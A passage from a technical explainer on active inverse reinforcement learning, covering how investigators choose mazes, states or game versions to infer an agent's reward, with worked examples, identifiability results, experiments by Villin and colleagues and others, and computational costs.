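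Their greedy rule chooses the next environment by its worst case. For each environment on the menu, the investigator finds the possible outcome that would shrink the consistent set least, then picks the environment where this smallest reduction is largest. Unlike expected information gain, the rule doesn't use the probabilities of the outcomes, so the two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose 16 goals remain. One test splits them into two groups of 8. Another has eight possible outcomes, seven of which would each identify a single goal, while the eighth would leave 9 goals. The worst-case rule selects the even split because it leaves at most 8 goals rather than 9. If the 16 goals are equally likely, the other test has a much higher expected information gain, 2.2 bits against 1. A worst-case rule makes sense when the investigator has no basis for the probabilities, or when the agent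 might have been built to be hard to identify.

The greedy rule has a guarantee because the volume it removes is *submodular*, meaning it has diminishing returns. An environment with a given outcome rules out a fixed region of rewards, so it removes less volume if earlier environments have already ruled out part of that region.

Suppose the best plan of n environments is guaranteed to remove a volume V. At each step of the greedy search, some single environment is guaranteed to remove at least 1/n of the remaining shortfall from V, because otherwise n environments together could not make it up. The greedy rule removes at least that much each time, so after B environments the shortfall is at most V(1 − 1/n)ᴮ, which is less than Ve^(−B/n). To come within 1% of what the best plan of 10 environments achieves, the greedy rule needs at most 10 × ln 100, or about 46, environments. Volume is only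 a proxy, though, because a set of consistent rewards with very little volume can still be long in one direction, leaving the value of some square very uncertain.

Amin and Singh tried the rule on simulated agents in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The discount factor was 0.8. They measured the error as the largest mistake on any one square, averaged over 20 simulations. They compared the rule with two methods that built mazes at random without using earlier results.

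| Method | Mazes used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Better of the two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

An estimate that identified the valuable square and gave all the others 0 would have an error of 1. After 25 mazes, the random methods had hardly improved on that, while greedy choice had estimated the lesser squares fairly well. The discount factor helps explain the gap. A mouse on a square worth 1 will stay there only if the square worth 10 is at least 12 steps away. The big reward then starts 11 steps later than the small one, and 0.8¹¹ is slightly less than a tenth, whereas 0.8¹⁰ is slightly more. In an open grid with the big reward in the middle, no square is that far from it, so the mouse always leaves. The investigator needs walls that force a long detour, in the right place for the rewards still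 under consideration.

The greedy method did this by choosing the best of only 10 random mazes in each round, judging them by 1,000 rewards sampled from the consistent set. The experiment doesn't show how it compares with a carefully designed fixed set of mazes, because the two methods it was compared with both drew mazes at random. At the end, every method picked one estimate from the consistent set using a procedure that favoured rewards with many zeros, which suited mazes where 94 of the 100 squares had zero reward.

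### How many tests a list of goals requires

When the hypothesis set is a list of N goals, the *query complexity* is the number of tests needed to identify the right one, in the worst case or on average. Suppose for now that each goal fully determines the outcome of every test. A test with two outcomes is not guaranteed to rule out more than half of the goals, so the worst case takes at least log₂ N tests, which is 4 for 16 goals. Whether the investigator can get near that number depends on which tests are available.

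Suppose a mouse wants exactly one of 16 foods. If the investigator can put any 8 of them in the left arm of a maze and the other 8 in the right, four runs identify the food. If each run can offer only one food, which the mouse takes or leaves, the worst case is 15 runs, and the average is 8.4 when the foods are equally likely. Now suppose the investigator knows the food is cheese and wants to find out how far the mouse will walk for it, with 16 possible limits. The investigator can put the cheese at any distance, see whether the mouse sets off, and halve the range of possible limits each time.

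| Question about the mouse | What one test can do | Adaptive design, worst case | Fixed test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 16 foods it wants | Divide the foods into any two groups | 4 | 4 |
| Which of 16 distances is its limit | Compare the limit with one distance | 4 | 15 |
| Which of 16 foods it wants | Offer a single food | 15 | 15 |

Adaptive choice saves tests only in the second row. With free grouping, the investigator can number the foods in binary and fix the four tests in advance, one for each digit. With single offers, the order hardly matters, because each refusal rules out only one food. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) draws the same contrast for N hypotheses. With an unsuitable set of tests, the guarantee for repeated halving is no better than the N steps of trying the hypotheses one by one, but with tests on freely chosen halves, quarters and so on,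 log₂ N tests are enough. An investigator with many candidate goals may therefore gain more from inventing a new kind of test than from choosing better among existing ones.

The worst case can also overstate how many tests are needed on average. Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, studied a family of simple classifiers in which identifying some members requires all m available tests, but the average number needed across the whole family grows only with log m.

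Finding the best plan is hard, so most investigators would pick the test that splits the remaining goals most evenly by probability. Dasgupta proved that this method uses, on average, at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many tests as the best plan, where p is the initial probability of the least likely goal. For 16 equally likely goals the factor is 11, which makes the bound useless because 15 tests would be enough in any case. The bound starts to matter for long lists of goals. With a million equally likely goals and a best plan that averages 20 tests, the method needs at most about 1,100 on average.

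Greedy splitting can take many more tests than the best plan when the goals are not equally likely, because the test that splits them best now may leave goals that are hard to tell apart later. Dasgupta constructed lists of 2n + 1 goals for which the best plan takes fewer than 3 tests on average, while greedy splitting takes at least n/2. With 201 goals, greedy splitting takes at least 50 tests on average.

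Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the idea of diminishing returns to tests whose outcomes are uncertain. A measure of progress is *adaptive submodular* if the expected benefit of a test, given the results so far, never rises as more results come in:

Δ(t | results so far) ≥ Δ(t | results so far and any further results)

When outcomes are free of noise, the probability of the goals ruled out has this property, but information gain doesn't. If 16 foods are equally likely to be the goal, a test that offers only cheddar is expected to give 0.34 bits. Once other tests have left only cheddar and one other food, the same test is expected to give a full bit, while the probability it is expected to rule out has fallen from 0.117 to 0.063. However, when each test has two possible outcomes and the goal determines which one occurs, both measures always favour the most even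 split, so the guarantees for greedy splitting also cover an investigator who maximises expected information gain.

Golovin and Krause proved that after any number of tests, greedy choice achieves on average at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best adaptive plan of the same length would. Their bound on the number of tests needed for full identification is looser than Dasgupta's, but their argument extends more easily to other problems. It covers tests with different costs, where the investigator divides each test's expected benefit by its cost, and starting probabilities that are somewhat wrong. If each probability is within a factor of 2 of the correct one, greedy choice still achieves at least 22% of the best plan's value. The argument fails when one test makes another more useful, as with the colleague whose beliefs and goal an investigator could separate only by combining two tests.

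### When the answers are noisy

Halving works badly with an agent that sometimes makes the wrong choice. If each answer is wrong one time in ten, all four answers about the 16 foods are right with probability 66%, and all seven answers about the gambles on one state with probability 48%. A wrong answer also rules out the true goal permanently, just as a single walk ruled out coffee when the investigator assumed the colleague was optimal. The investigator can avoid this by reweighting the goals with Bayes' rule instead of deleting any. An answer that is wrong one time in ten gives at most 0.53 bits of information, so even ideal tests would need seven or eight answers to come close to certainty among 16 goals, compared with four when the agent makes no mistakes.

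Amin and Singh's proofs assume that agents never make mistakes, and their search would be especially unreliable with agents that do. Each gamble is closer in value to the state than the one before. By the seventh, the two options differ by less than a hundredth of the whole range, so a softmax agent would choose almost at random unless its temperature was very low.

Repeating a question helps if the errors are independent, though the number of tests needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half. If the error is persistent, repetition is useless. A mouse that avoids the left arm of a maze because of a draught will avoid it every time. Golovin and Krause point out that with persistent noise the natural measure of progress can lose its diminishing returns, so the investigator needs a substitute that keeps them, such as the rule from Golovin and colleagues that counts broken pairs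 of hypotheses.

### Two environments for a softmax agent

Noise of a known form can also be useful. An optimal agent's choices show only which option it prefers, but the frequencies of a softmax agent's choices also show how strong the preference is. In principle, this reduces the number of environments needed to two.

Before the coffee machine arrived, the colleague walked down with probability 0.88, which at temperature 1 means that walking was worth 2 units more to her than staying. Those 2 units could come from the café (3 for what she gets there, minus 1 for the walk) or from enjoying the stairs. While the stairs lead to the café, we can't tell these explanations apart however long we watch her. If builders rerouted the stairs to a storeroom, a colleague who liked the stairs would still take them with probability 0.88, but one who wanted the café would take them with probability 0.27.

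Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much one environment leaves open. Take a policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The reward

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes π the right policy for a softmax agent, where T gives the probability of each next state s′ and the sum runs over all of them. The function v is the value of being in each state, and the observed behaviour puts no restriction on it. In a grid with 100 squares and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers (it may depend on the action as well as the state), the policy supplies 300 independent ones, and 100 remain free.

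A second environment with the same reward and different dynamics provides a second expression for the 400 rewards. Setting the two expressions equal gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, the values of the 100 states in each environment. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. Cao and colleagues showed that changing the discount factor can have the same effect as changing the dynamics, although an investigator can rarely control how an agent discounts.

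Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how to calculate, before running any test, whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. The investigator builds a matrix from only the dynamics and discount factors, then computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. For 100 states the rank must be 199. In one of their grids, moves sometimes sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. Changing how often this happened from 40% to 20% was enough to recover the reward, without moving any walls. All 100 pairs of randomly generated dynamics they tried, with 18 states and 5 actions, also passed the check.

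The assumptions are demanding. The agent must follow the softmax rule exactly, the investigator must know its temperature, and the reward must be the same in both environments. The investigator also needs many observations in each environment, because the formula contains the logarithm of each action's probability, and an action that the agent takes one time in a hundred has a 37% chance of never appearing in a hundred tries. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments only just differ enough, small errors in the estimated probabilities can turn into large errors in the reward. A rank check alone can't detect this, so Rolland and colleagues add a version with a safety margin for dynamics that the investigator has only estimated.

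The choice of environments also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous for use in another. In its example, a reward learned in one environment works in both, but a reward learned in the other may not. The theorems about two environments don't establish which two an investigator with few demonstrations should pick. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses that problem.

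### When no set of environments is enough

Some parts of a reward can't be identified however many environments the investigator uses. Rolland et al. proved this for any problem with an *exogenous* variable, one that affects the agent but that the agent can't influence, such as the weather. If the colleague is happier on sunny days, sunshine adds to her reward, but she can't make the sun shine, so this part of her reward never changes what she does.

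Failing to identify the reward matters less if the investigator only wants predictions. In a 400-state grid where a random wind pushed the agent, Rolland and colleagues couldn't identify the reward from any number of environments. But after they had observed agents under four wind patterns, all the rewards still consistent with the data led to the correct policy under new wind patterns. Their test for this also compares ranks, and it passes when observing the agent in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. Such predictions hold only while the agent can't control a variable like the wind. If it could stop the wind, the hidden part of its reward could affect its behaviour.

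An investigator can also narrow the set of candidate rewards. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, with productivity shocks it can't control, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (its sales, its existing capital and its new investment), they could recover the weights exactly. The result depends on that assumption being right.

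If several rewards are still possible after the last test the investigator can run, the usual practice is to select one and proceed as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead recommend choosing the option whose worst-case loss across the remaining rewards is smallest. Suppose the colleague may value only coffee (1, 0) or only company (0, 1), and the loss is the distance between the investigator's estimate and the truth. Choosing either reward risks an error of about 1.41. Choosing the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), limits the error to about 0.71, even though neither hypothesis says she values both. If that worst-case loss is small enough for the purpose at hand, the investigator can stop testing and leave the goal ambiguous.

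## Choosing among a hundred mazes when every prediction is costly

Amin and Singh's psychologist could build any maze and saw what the mouse would do from every square. Most investigators have a fixed set of environments and see only one path per run. If they have 100 mazes but can do only 20 runs, they have to choose which mazes to use. Choosing well requires predicting how the agent would behave in each maze under each candidate goal, which can take more computation than the rest of the investigation.

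### What the investigator can ask for

Lopes, Melo and Montesano began work on active IRL in 2009 with a small query, in which the investigator names a state and the agent, usually a human expert, gives the action they would take there. Their rule queries the state where the investigator is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can go wrong with two states and a fairly reliable expert. In the first state, the investigator already knows the best action. Its reward is either 5 or 7, and the alternative's is 1. In the second, two actions each have a reward of 2 or 3, and the investigator can't tell which is better. The rule scores the first state 1.0 and the second 0.86, so it queries the first. But the expert picks the best action there more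 than 99.9% of the time whether its reward is 5 or 7, so an answer gives only about 0.00015 bits of information about the reward. An answer in the second state gives 0.085 bits, over 500 times as much.

People often find it easier to give a longer record. A driver, for example, would rather spend five minutes in a simulator than label many unrelated snapshots. The investigator can therefore choose a starting state and record the whole path, which this literature calls a *demonstration*. Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed starting the expert where their actions would be hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tried this rule in a small grid with a jail in one corner that nobody can leave. The expert acts at random in the jail because nothing they do there makes any difference. The rule therefore started them in jail every time, and the demonstrations gave no information about their goals. As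 with the coin beside the monster, the outcome was uncertain whatever the agent wanted. Choosing the starting state by expected information gain instead led to an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

Whole paths reveal more per query than single actions, but they also contain more actions. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024), paths averaged 8.8 steps, and one path was more informative than one single-state query but less informative than 8.8 well-chosen ones. The better choice therefore depends on how much effort each takes to collect.

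An investigator can also choose the environment. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pick the one where a policy planned with current knowledge would do worst. For each environment e they compute

regret(e) = min over π of Σ pᵢ [V*ᵢ(e) − Vᵢ(π, e)]

where pᵢ is the current probability of goal i, V*ᵢ(e) is the most an agent could earn in e if goal i were correct, and Vᵢ(π, e) is what policy π would earn. Suppose a mouse wants cheese with probability 0.7 and water with probability 0.3, and getting what it wants is worth 1. In a maze where it can reach only one of them, the best single policy goes for the cheese, and the regret is 0.3. In a maze where one route passes both, the regret is 0, and the investigator has no reason to use it.

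This score is unaffected by differences between goals that never change how well a policy does. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that once the regret is 0 in every available environment, planning with the average of the remaining rewards is optimal in all of them. An investigator who wants only a good policy can stop there, even if the exact reward is still unknown.

They tested the rule on a maze with three goal squares and some lava, where the method could move walls between rounds. After observing two paths in each of three mazes it chose, the method had located all three goals and most of the lava. In a fixed maze, the agent always went to the nearest goal, so the method never found the other two. Random mazes also missed goals. The gains were less consistent in physics simulations. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, chosen environments did better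 than random ones in a continuous maze (71 against 53) and with a swimming robot (69 against 53), but slightly worse with a hopping robot (52 against 56) and a running one (35 against 40).

### How Villin and colleagues pick the next environment

Kleine Buening and colleagues could not bound the number of demonstrations their method would need. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove such a bound for a similar problem. The investigator has a finite set of environments. The agent follows the softmax rule at a known temperature σ, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the experiments, each combination of square and action has its own weight, so a maze of 49 squares with five actions has 245 unknown weights.

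The method keeps a single best estimate of the weights, rather than a list of possible goals, and a measure of how precisely the data determine that estimate. For example, the data may determine how much more the agent values cheese than water, but not how much it values either compared with resting.

That measure depends on how strongly the agent's behaviour would change if its reward changed slightly. With a temperature of 1, the colleague who gained 2 from the walk to the café went on 88% of mornings. If she valued the walk slightly more, that probability would rise at a rate of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.1 per unit of reward. If she were indifferent, the rate would be 0.25, the maximum. If the walk were worth 7 to her, she would go on 999 mornings out of 1,000, and the rate would be only 0.0009. We could then learn from watching her that she likes the walk a lot, but hardly anything about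 how much.

In a whole environment, the rate becomes a table with a row and a column for each weight:

J(e) = (1/σ) E[A(τ) A(τ)ᵀ]

τ is a path the agent might take, and E is the average over its paths. A(τ) lists how much more of each feature the path collected than the agent would have on average, added up choice by choice. In a maze where only the agent's own choices are random, J(e) is the covariance of the feature counts across paths, divided by σ. vᵀJ(e)v measures how much a small change v in the weights would alter the agent's behaviour in e. If it is 0, no amount of watching the agent in e can reveal the change, as with the stairs that led only to the café.

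J(e) depends on the reward, which the investigator doesn't know yet. The method therefore starts with a warm-up that goes through the whole stock in turn, known as *round-robin*. After that it repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the weights from all the demonstrations so far.
2. Use the estimate to compute J(e) for every environment, and add up the tables for the environments already used, counting repeats, to get J_total.
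3. Score each environment by how much it could still reveal compared with what the investigator already knows:

   g(e) = max over v of vᵀJ(e)v / vᵀJ_totalv

4. Watch the agent in the environment with the highest score.

Suppose one maze reveals only how much the mouse values cheese, and each demonstration there gives 4 units of information. Another reveals only how much it values water, and each demonstration gives 1 unit. After two demonstrations in the cheese maze and one in the water maze, the totals are 8 and 1. The method scores each maze by dividing the information one more demonstration would add by the total so far, which gives 4/8 = 0.5 for the cheese maze and 1/1 = 1 for the water maze. It therefore picks the water maze, although a demonstration there gives only a quarter as much information.

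The score also bounds how wrong the estimate can be. J_total determines how far the estimated weights are likely to be from the true ones, and J(e) determines how much such an error lowers the reward earned in environment e. Villin and colleagues measure this loss as a *shortfall*, which is how much less a policy planned with the estimate earns under the true reward than the best policy. After the warm-up, the shortfall in e is, with high probability, at most g(e) times a quantity that is the same for every environment. Choosing the highest score therefore means choosing the environment where the estimate might be doing worst. Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked for that environment, but they measured how badly the estimate might be doing by averaging over candidate goals.

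The bound on the worst shortfall in the stock then falls roughly in proportion to

d* · d / N

where N is the number of demonstrations, d is the number of independent reward differences that the stock can reveal, and d* also grows with the randomness in the environments. Twice as many demonstrations halve the bound. The error in the weights shrinks only with the square root of N, but the shortfall depends on the square of that error.

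This formula doesn't depend on the size of the stock, although a larger stock lengthens the warm-up. Suppose nine of ten environments are copies of one another and the tenth reveals something the others don't. After 100 demonstrations, round-robin has used the tenth 10 times. The active rule keeps the two scores level, so it has used the tenth about 50 times and gathered about five times as much of the information that only the tenth provides.

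If a reward difference does not affect behaviour in any environment in the stock, choosing among those environments cannot reveal it. If behaviour in a new environment does depend on that difference, the bound gains a term that more demonstrations from the stock cannot reduce. To remove that term, the investigator has to add an environment that reveals the difference.

A wrong assumption about the agent's temperature adds a similar fixed error, which grows with the square of the mistake. A temperature that is off by 20% adds about four times as much error as one that is off by 10%.

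### Ten environments of four kinds

For the first experiment, Villin and colleagues built sets of ten environments with 20 states and five actions each, and gave each method 100 demonstrations. The sets differed in how much their environments had in common. In *equivalent* sets, every environment gave the same information about the reward. In *similar* sets, a reward learned in one environment worked well in the others. In *uniformly diverse* sets, a reward learned in one environment worked about equally poorly in all the others. In *arbitrarily diverse* sets, some environments had a lot in common and others had little.

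Active choice gained nothing in the equivalent sets, where all scores are always tied. It gained little in the uniformly diverse sets, because every environment reveals something different and the rule ends up using each one about equally often, as round-robin does. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, it concentrated on a few environments that had much in common with the others and on the one that had the least in common with them. There, round-robin's final worst shortfall was about three times that of active choice.

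The researchers also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst shortfall among them, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
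| All 100 demonstrations in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, varying the environment mattered more than choosing it well. Round-robin cut the shortfall from 18.18 to 3.15, and active choice cut it only slightly further, to 2.86. The gain from active choice in the other column is probably close to the largest we should expect, because the researchers built those sets with a search that rewarded unevenness.

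### A hundred mazes

The second experiment used mazes of 49 squares. The agent earned a reward by waiting on any of three goal squares, each worth a different random amount. A program generated 100 mazes, from nearly empty ones to ones with a shortest route of about 44 steps. In roughly a third of them, the agent couldn't reach any goal.

Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the shortfall that round-robin reached with 100. With a warm-up that took a third of the budget, active choice matched the version without a warm-up after about 60 demonstrations. Round-robin is a weak baseline here because it can use each maze only once in 100 demonstrations, but active choice also did better, by a smaller margin, with sets of 5 and 20 mazes.

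The rule often picked mazes where the agent couldn't reach a goal. In a solvable maze, the agent heads for a goal and waits there, which reveals little about the squares it passes or avoids. When walls cut off all the goals but leave plenty of open space, a softmax agent wanders evenly over the squares it can reach. This shows that those squares are all worth about the same, because the agent would linger on any square worth even slightly more. At the temperature of 0.05 used in these experiments, an advantage of only 0.05 makes an action 2.7 times as likely. Ruling out small differences matters because an estimate that wrongly puts a small reward on an empty corner could send a policy there in the next maze.

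Kleine Buening and colleagues, by contrast, write that unsolvable mazes yield no information. They were worried about random walls that block the expert in, and a maze where the agent can hardly move does reveal almost nothing. An unsolvable maze with room to move is informative only if the agent behaves like a softmax agent. A person who saw that the goals were out of reach might sit down and wait for the experiment to end, and anyone using the method would conclude that the person valued the square where they sat.

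### Why skipping the warm-up worked

In theory, the warm-up must be long because the scores are reliable only once the estimate is close to the truth. The information it must collect grows with the fourth power of the path length and also depends on several worst-case constants. With the settings in these experiments, the formula gives a warm-up of at least millions of demonstrations. The researchers had 100, so they tuned the length of the warm-up instead.

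In the arbitrarily diverse sets, a longer warm-up always gave worse results. Using a third of the budget for it increased the shortfall by about 15%, and using half increased it by no more than 30%. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule already does the warm-up's job. At the start, the investigator knows nothing about most reward differences, so environments that reveal new ones score very high and the rule chooses them first. Round-robin also reveals these differences, but it uses some demonstrations on near-duplicate environments.

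The scores can also be useful when the estimate is poor. The researchers tested a fixed test suite, for which they chose every environment before seeing any demonstrations by computing J(e) as if the agent moved at random. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, one version of this suite nearly matched its adaptive counterpart in the new environments, with a shortfall of 12.64 against 12.40. But in the mazes, the fixed suite did worse than round-robin. The scores were probably misleading there because an agent that heads straight for one of three goals behaves very differently from one that moves at random. The adaptive version starts from the same assumption but corrects it after the first demonstration.

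Villin and colleagues simulated the agent with the softmax rule their method assumes, and gave the method the correct temperature. The experiments therefore show how well the method chooses when its model of the agent is right.

### Counting the planning problems

To compute expected information gain, the investigator must predict how an agent with each possible goal would act in each maze. Each prediction requires solving a planning problem, so with 50 goals and 100 mazes, there are 5,000 to solve before the first test.

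The number of planning solutions needed depends on the kind of query. One solution covers every state in an environment, so an investigator who chooses only among states or starting points in that environment can reuse the same solution for every query.

| The investigator chooses | The agent provides | Planning problems to score 100 options against 50 goals |
|---|---|---|
| A state | One action | 50 |
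| A starting state | A path | 50 |
| An environment | A path | 5,000 |

If the 50 goals are a fixed list, the investigator can solve the 5,000 problems once, store the predictions, and then update only the goals' probabilities after each test. If the goals are sampled from a continuous range of rewards and the investigator draws a new sample after each result, they have to solve another 5,000 problems each time, or half a million over 100 tests.

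For a maze of 49 squares, one planning problem takes about 1.2 million arithmetic operations, so a computer can solve 5,000 of them in seconds. For a simulated robot, each problem requires a training run, and at ten minutes per run, 5,000 runs would take one machine five weeks. Kleine Buening and colleagues needed between half a day and a full day for five rounds with their robots, even though they scored only five environments per round and never had more than four candidate rewards.

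Their method adds a candidate reward after every round, so scoring the mazes takes more computation each time. With 100 mazes, it has to solve about 5,000 planning problems in round 50 and about half a million over 100 rounds. Villin and colleagues plan only one policy per maze, using the current estimate, and compute J(e) from it. This takes 100 planning problems per round, or 10,000 over 100 rounds.

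Total computation falls by much less than a factor of fifty, because estimating the reward also takes planning. Villin and colleagues improve their estimate in 100 small steps per round, and each step requires solving one planning problem for every different maze used so far. In round 50, that could add another 5,000 problems. This planning is needed whichever rule chooses the mazes, though a rule that keeps returning to the same few mazes also reduces the number of problems here.

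They can work from a single estimate because they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent follows the softmax rule. The function they minimise to find the weights is then bowl-shaped, so the rewards that fit the data well form one connected region around the estimate. By contrast, separately listed goals, such as getting the coin or reaching the end wall, may have nothing plausible between them. The behaviour of an agent that almost wants the coin is little help in predicting how one that wants the wall would behave, so the investigator needs predictions for both.

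### Cheaper predictions and what they risk

An error in scoring the mazes usually wastes a test, but an error in the predictions used to update the probabilities can lead the investigator to the wrong goal. Updating also takes much less computation than scoring, because the investigator has to solve only 50 planning problems, one per goal, for the maze the agent ran. It therefore makes sense to use rough predictions to choose the maze and accurate ones to interpret the result.

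The simplest way to reduce computation is to score only some of the tests. Kleine Buening and colleagues scored a random subset of their environments each round, and Amin and Singh's greedy search looked at only ten random mazes at a time. With ten of 100 mazes, the sample has a 67% chance of including at least one of the best ten, but only a 10% chance of including any particular maze. Missing a particular maze hardly matters if many others are nearly as good. But if only one maze can separate the last two goals, the investigator will need ten rounds on average to sample it.

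Another way to reduce computation is to sample fewer rewards and simulate fewer paths. The standard estimate of expected information gain, which Bajgar and colleagues describe for whole paths, samples rewards from the posterior and simulates several paths for each. It divides each path's probability under the reward that generated it by the path's average probability under all the sampled rewards, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. The estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of rewards, which is 5.6 bits for 50 rewards, so very informative tests can all look equally good.

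Simulating the same number of paths from every starting state also uses most of the computation on poor candidates. Bajgar and colleagues simulated a few paths from each state, then kept adding paths for the state whose gain could plausibly be highest, given the average so far and its uncertainty. Dividing the paths evenly took about twice as many to do as well. However, their method can drop a good starting state early if its first few paths happen to look uninformative.

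An investigator can also do the planning beforehand. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) asked a simulated designer to choose between candidate reward functions, rather than observing an agent. Before asking anything, they drew a pool of 100 rewards and computed the behaviour each would produce. Choosing questions and updating on the answers then took no further planning, even though they were tracking a million possible true rewards. They built each question by adding one reward at a time, which did as well as searching through 10,000 random questions. The pool could be small because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. However, questions drawn from the pool cannot resolve uncertainty about a behaviour that none of its rewards produces.

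#### Inferring values instead of rewards

Computing the posterior over rewards is expensive for the same reason. The usual approach proposes thousands of rewards one after another and solves a planning problem for most of them. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by inferring the values Q first. Going from a reward to its values takes planning, but going back takes one line:

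R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The expectation is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to estimate the mean and uncertainty of each Q value and how the values vary together. It is *variational*, meaning it fits a simple, bell-shaped distribution to the posterior instead of drawing samples from it.

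A test on 100 random grids compared QVIRL with a slower sampling method that can reach the true posterior and with AVRIL, an older variational method. A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals did so in 90% of cases, the sampling method's in 89%, and AVRIL's in only 52%, because AVRIL was far too confident. With up to 30 queries, QVIRL learned almost as well as the sampling method, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10. Overconfidence makes further queries look uninformative, so the scores stop identifying the useful ones.

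QVIRL was less accurate than the sampling method about unlikely rewards. The researchers used each method's posterior to plan cautious policies, meant to do well in the worst 10% of cases, and scored them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100. In those worst cases, the policy planned with QVIRL's posterior scored 50, and the one planned with the sampling method's posterior scored 62. This is a drawback when the investigator most wants to rule out a goal that is improbable but dangerous.

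QVIRL solves only part of the problem of choosing among mazes, because Q values depend on where each action leads and so apply to only one environment. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues chose only starting states in their active experiments, so one set of values was enough. An investigator comparing 100 mazes would have to turn the values into rewards and then plan again in each maze, so most of the 5,000 planning problems would remain.

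#### Learning to predict

Villin and colleagues propose training one policy that takes the environment as an input, so that the investigator doesn't have to solve each maze separately. The same network could take the goal as an input too. Training would take a lot of computation, but each prediction afterwards would take a fraction of a second. Researchers call this *amortisation* because it spreads the computation used in training over many predictions. In an early attempt, Mandyam and colleagues solved the planning problem for a range of rewards beforehand and used those solutions to estimate the rest, but according to Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, this works only for very small problems.

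When the environment is slow to run, an investigator can also train a network to imitate it and plan in this learned simulator. Both shortcuts are least reliable in situations that differ from their training data, and a search for informative tests tends to select those situations. If the network wrongly predicts that a coin-seeking agent and a wall-seeking agent will behave differently in some odd maze, that error gives the maze a high score. To catch such errors, the investigator can solve the planning problem properly for the few highest-scoring mazes before running any of them. With 50 goals and the top three mazes, that means solving 150 problems instead of the 5,000 needed for all hundred mazes.

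With a large language model, researchers have no planning problem to solve, but they can get predictions from model organisms, which are models trained to have a known goal.

An *amortised design policy* goes further by choosing tests without scoring them. Before the investigation starts, researchers simulate many complete investigations, each with a known goal, and train a network to choose the next test from the results so far. The network can learn to plan several tests ahead, so it could in principle find the pair of tests in the corridor that a greedy investigator skips. It also chooses immediately, which helps when a volunteer is waiting for the next question. But the network is trained on the goals and noise that its designers simulated, and it produces no score that would alert the investigator to a poor choice. If someone thinks of a new goal halfway through, the investigator can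 add it to the posterior by solving about 50 planning problems, but the network will keep choosing tests that separate the old goals until someone retrains it.

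## Computed tests against tests picked by experts in a game played by people

Computing the next test is worth the effort only if it finds better tests than an experienced person would. In *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018) computed which version of a simple game should best separate three theories of how people play it, and asked economists and other behavioural researchers which version they would choose. They then ran both versions, along with three others, with players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

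### The Stop-Go game

The game has two players and two possible worlds, a and b. The world is a with probability π, and only Player 1 learns which world it is. Player 1 can choose Stop, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or Go, after which Player 2 picks Left or Right without knowing the world.

| World | Player 2 picks Left | Player 2 picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| a | Player 1 gets 0, Player 2 gets 2 | Player 1 gets A, Player 2 gets 0 |
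| b | Player 1 gets 2, Player 2 gets 0 | Player 1 gets 0, Player 2 gets A |

The experimenter sets π and the top prize, A. Each group plays three rounds, and everyone meets a new partner each time.

All the theories assume that players want money, but they differ on how players reason about each other. Designing a test to distinguish them is the same problem as with rival goals, because each theory assigns a probability to each choice. The predictions below are for π = 0.5 and A above 2.

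In the *equilibrium* theory, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Player 1 always plays Go in world a. If Player 1 never played Go in world b, Player 2 would take Go as a sign of world a and pick Left. Player 1 therefore also plays Go in world b with probability 2/A, which leaves Player 2 indifferent between Left and Right, and Player 2 picks each half the time.

In the *no-updating* theory, Player 2 learns nothing from Player 1's choice of Go, and Player 1 knows this. Player 2 always picks Right because A is more than 2, so Player 1 goes in world a and stops in world b.

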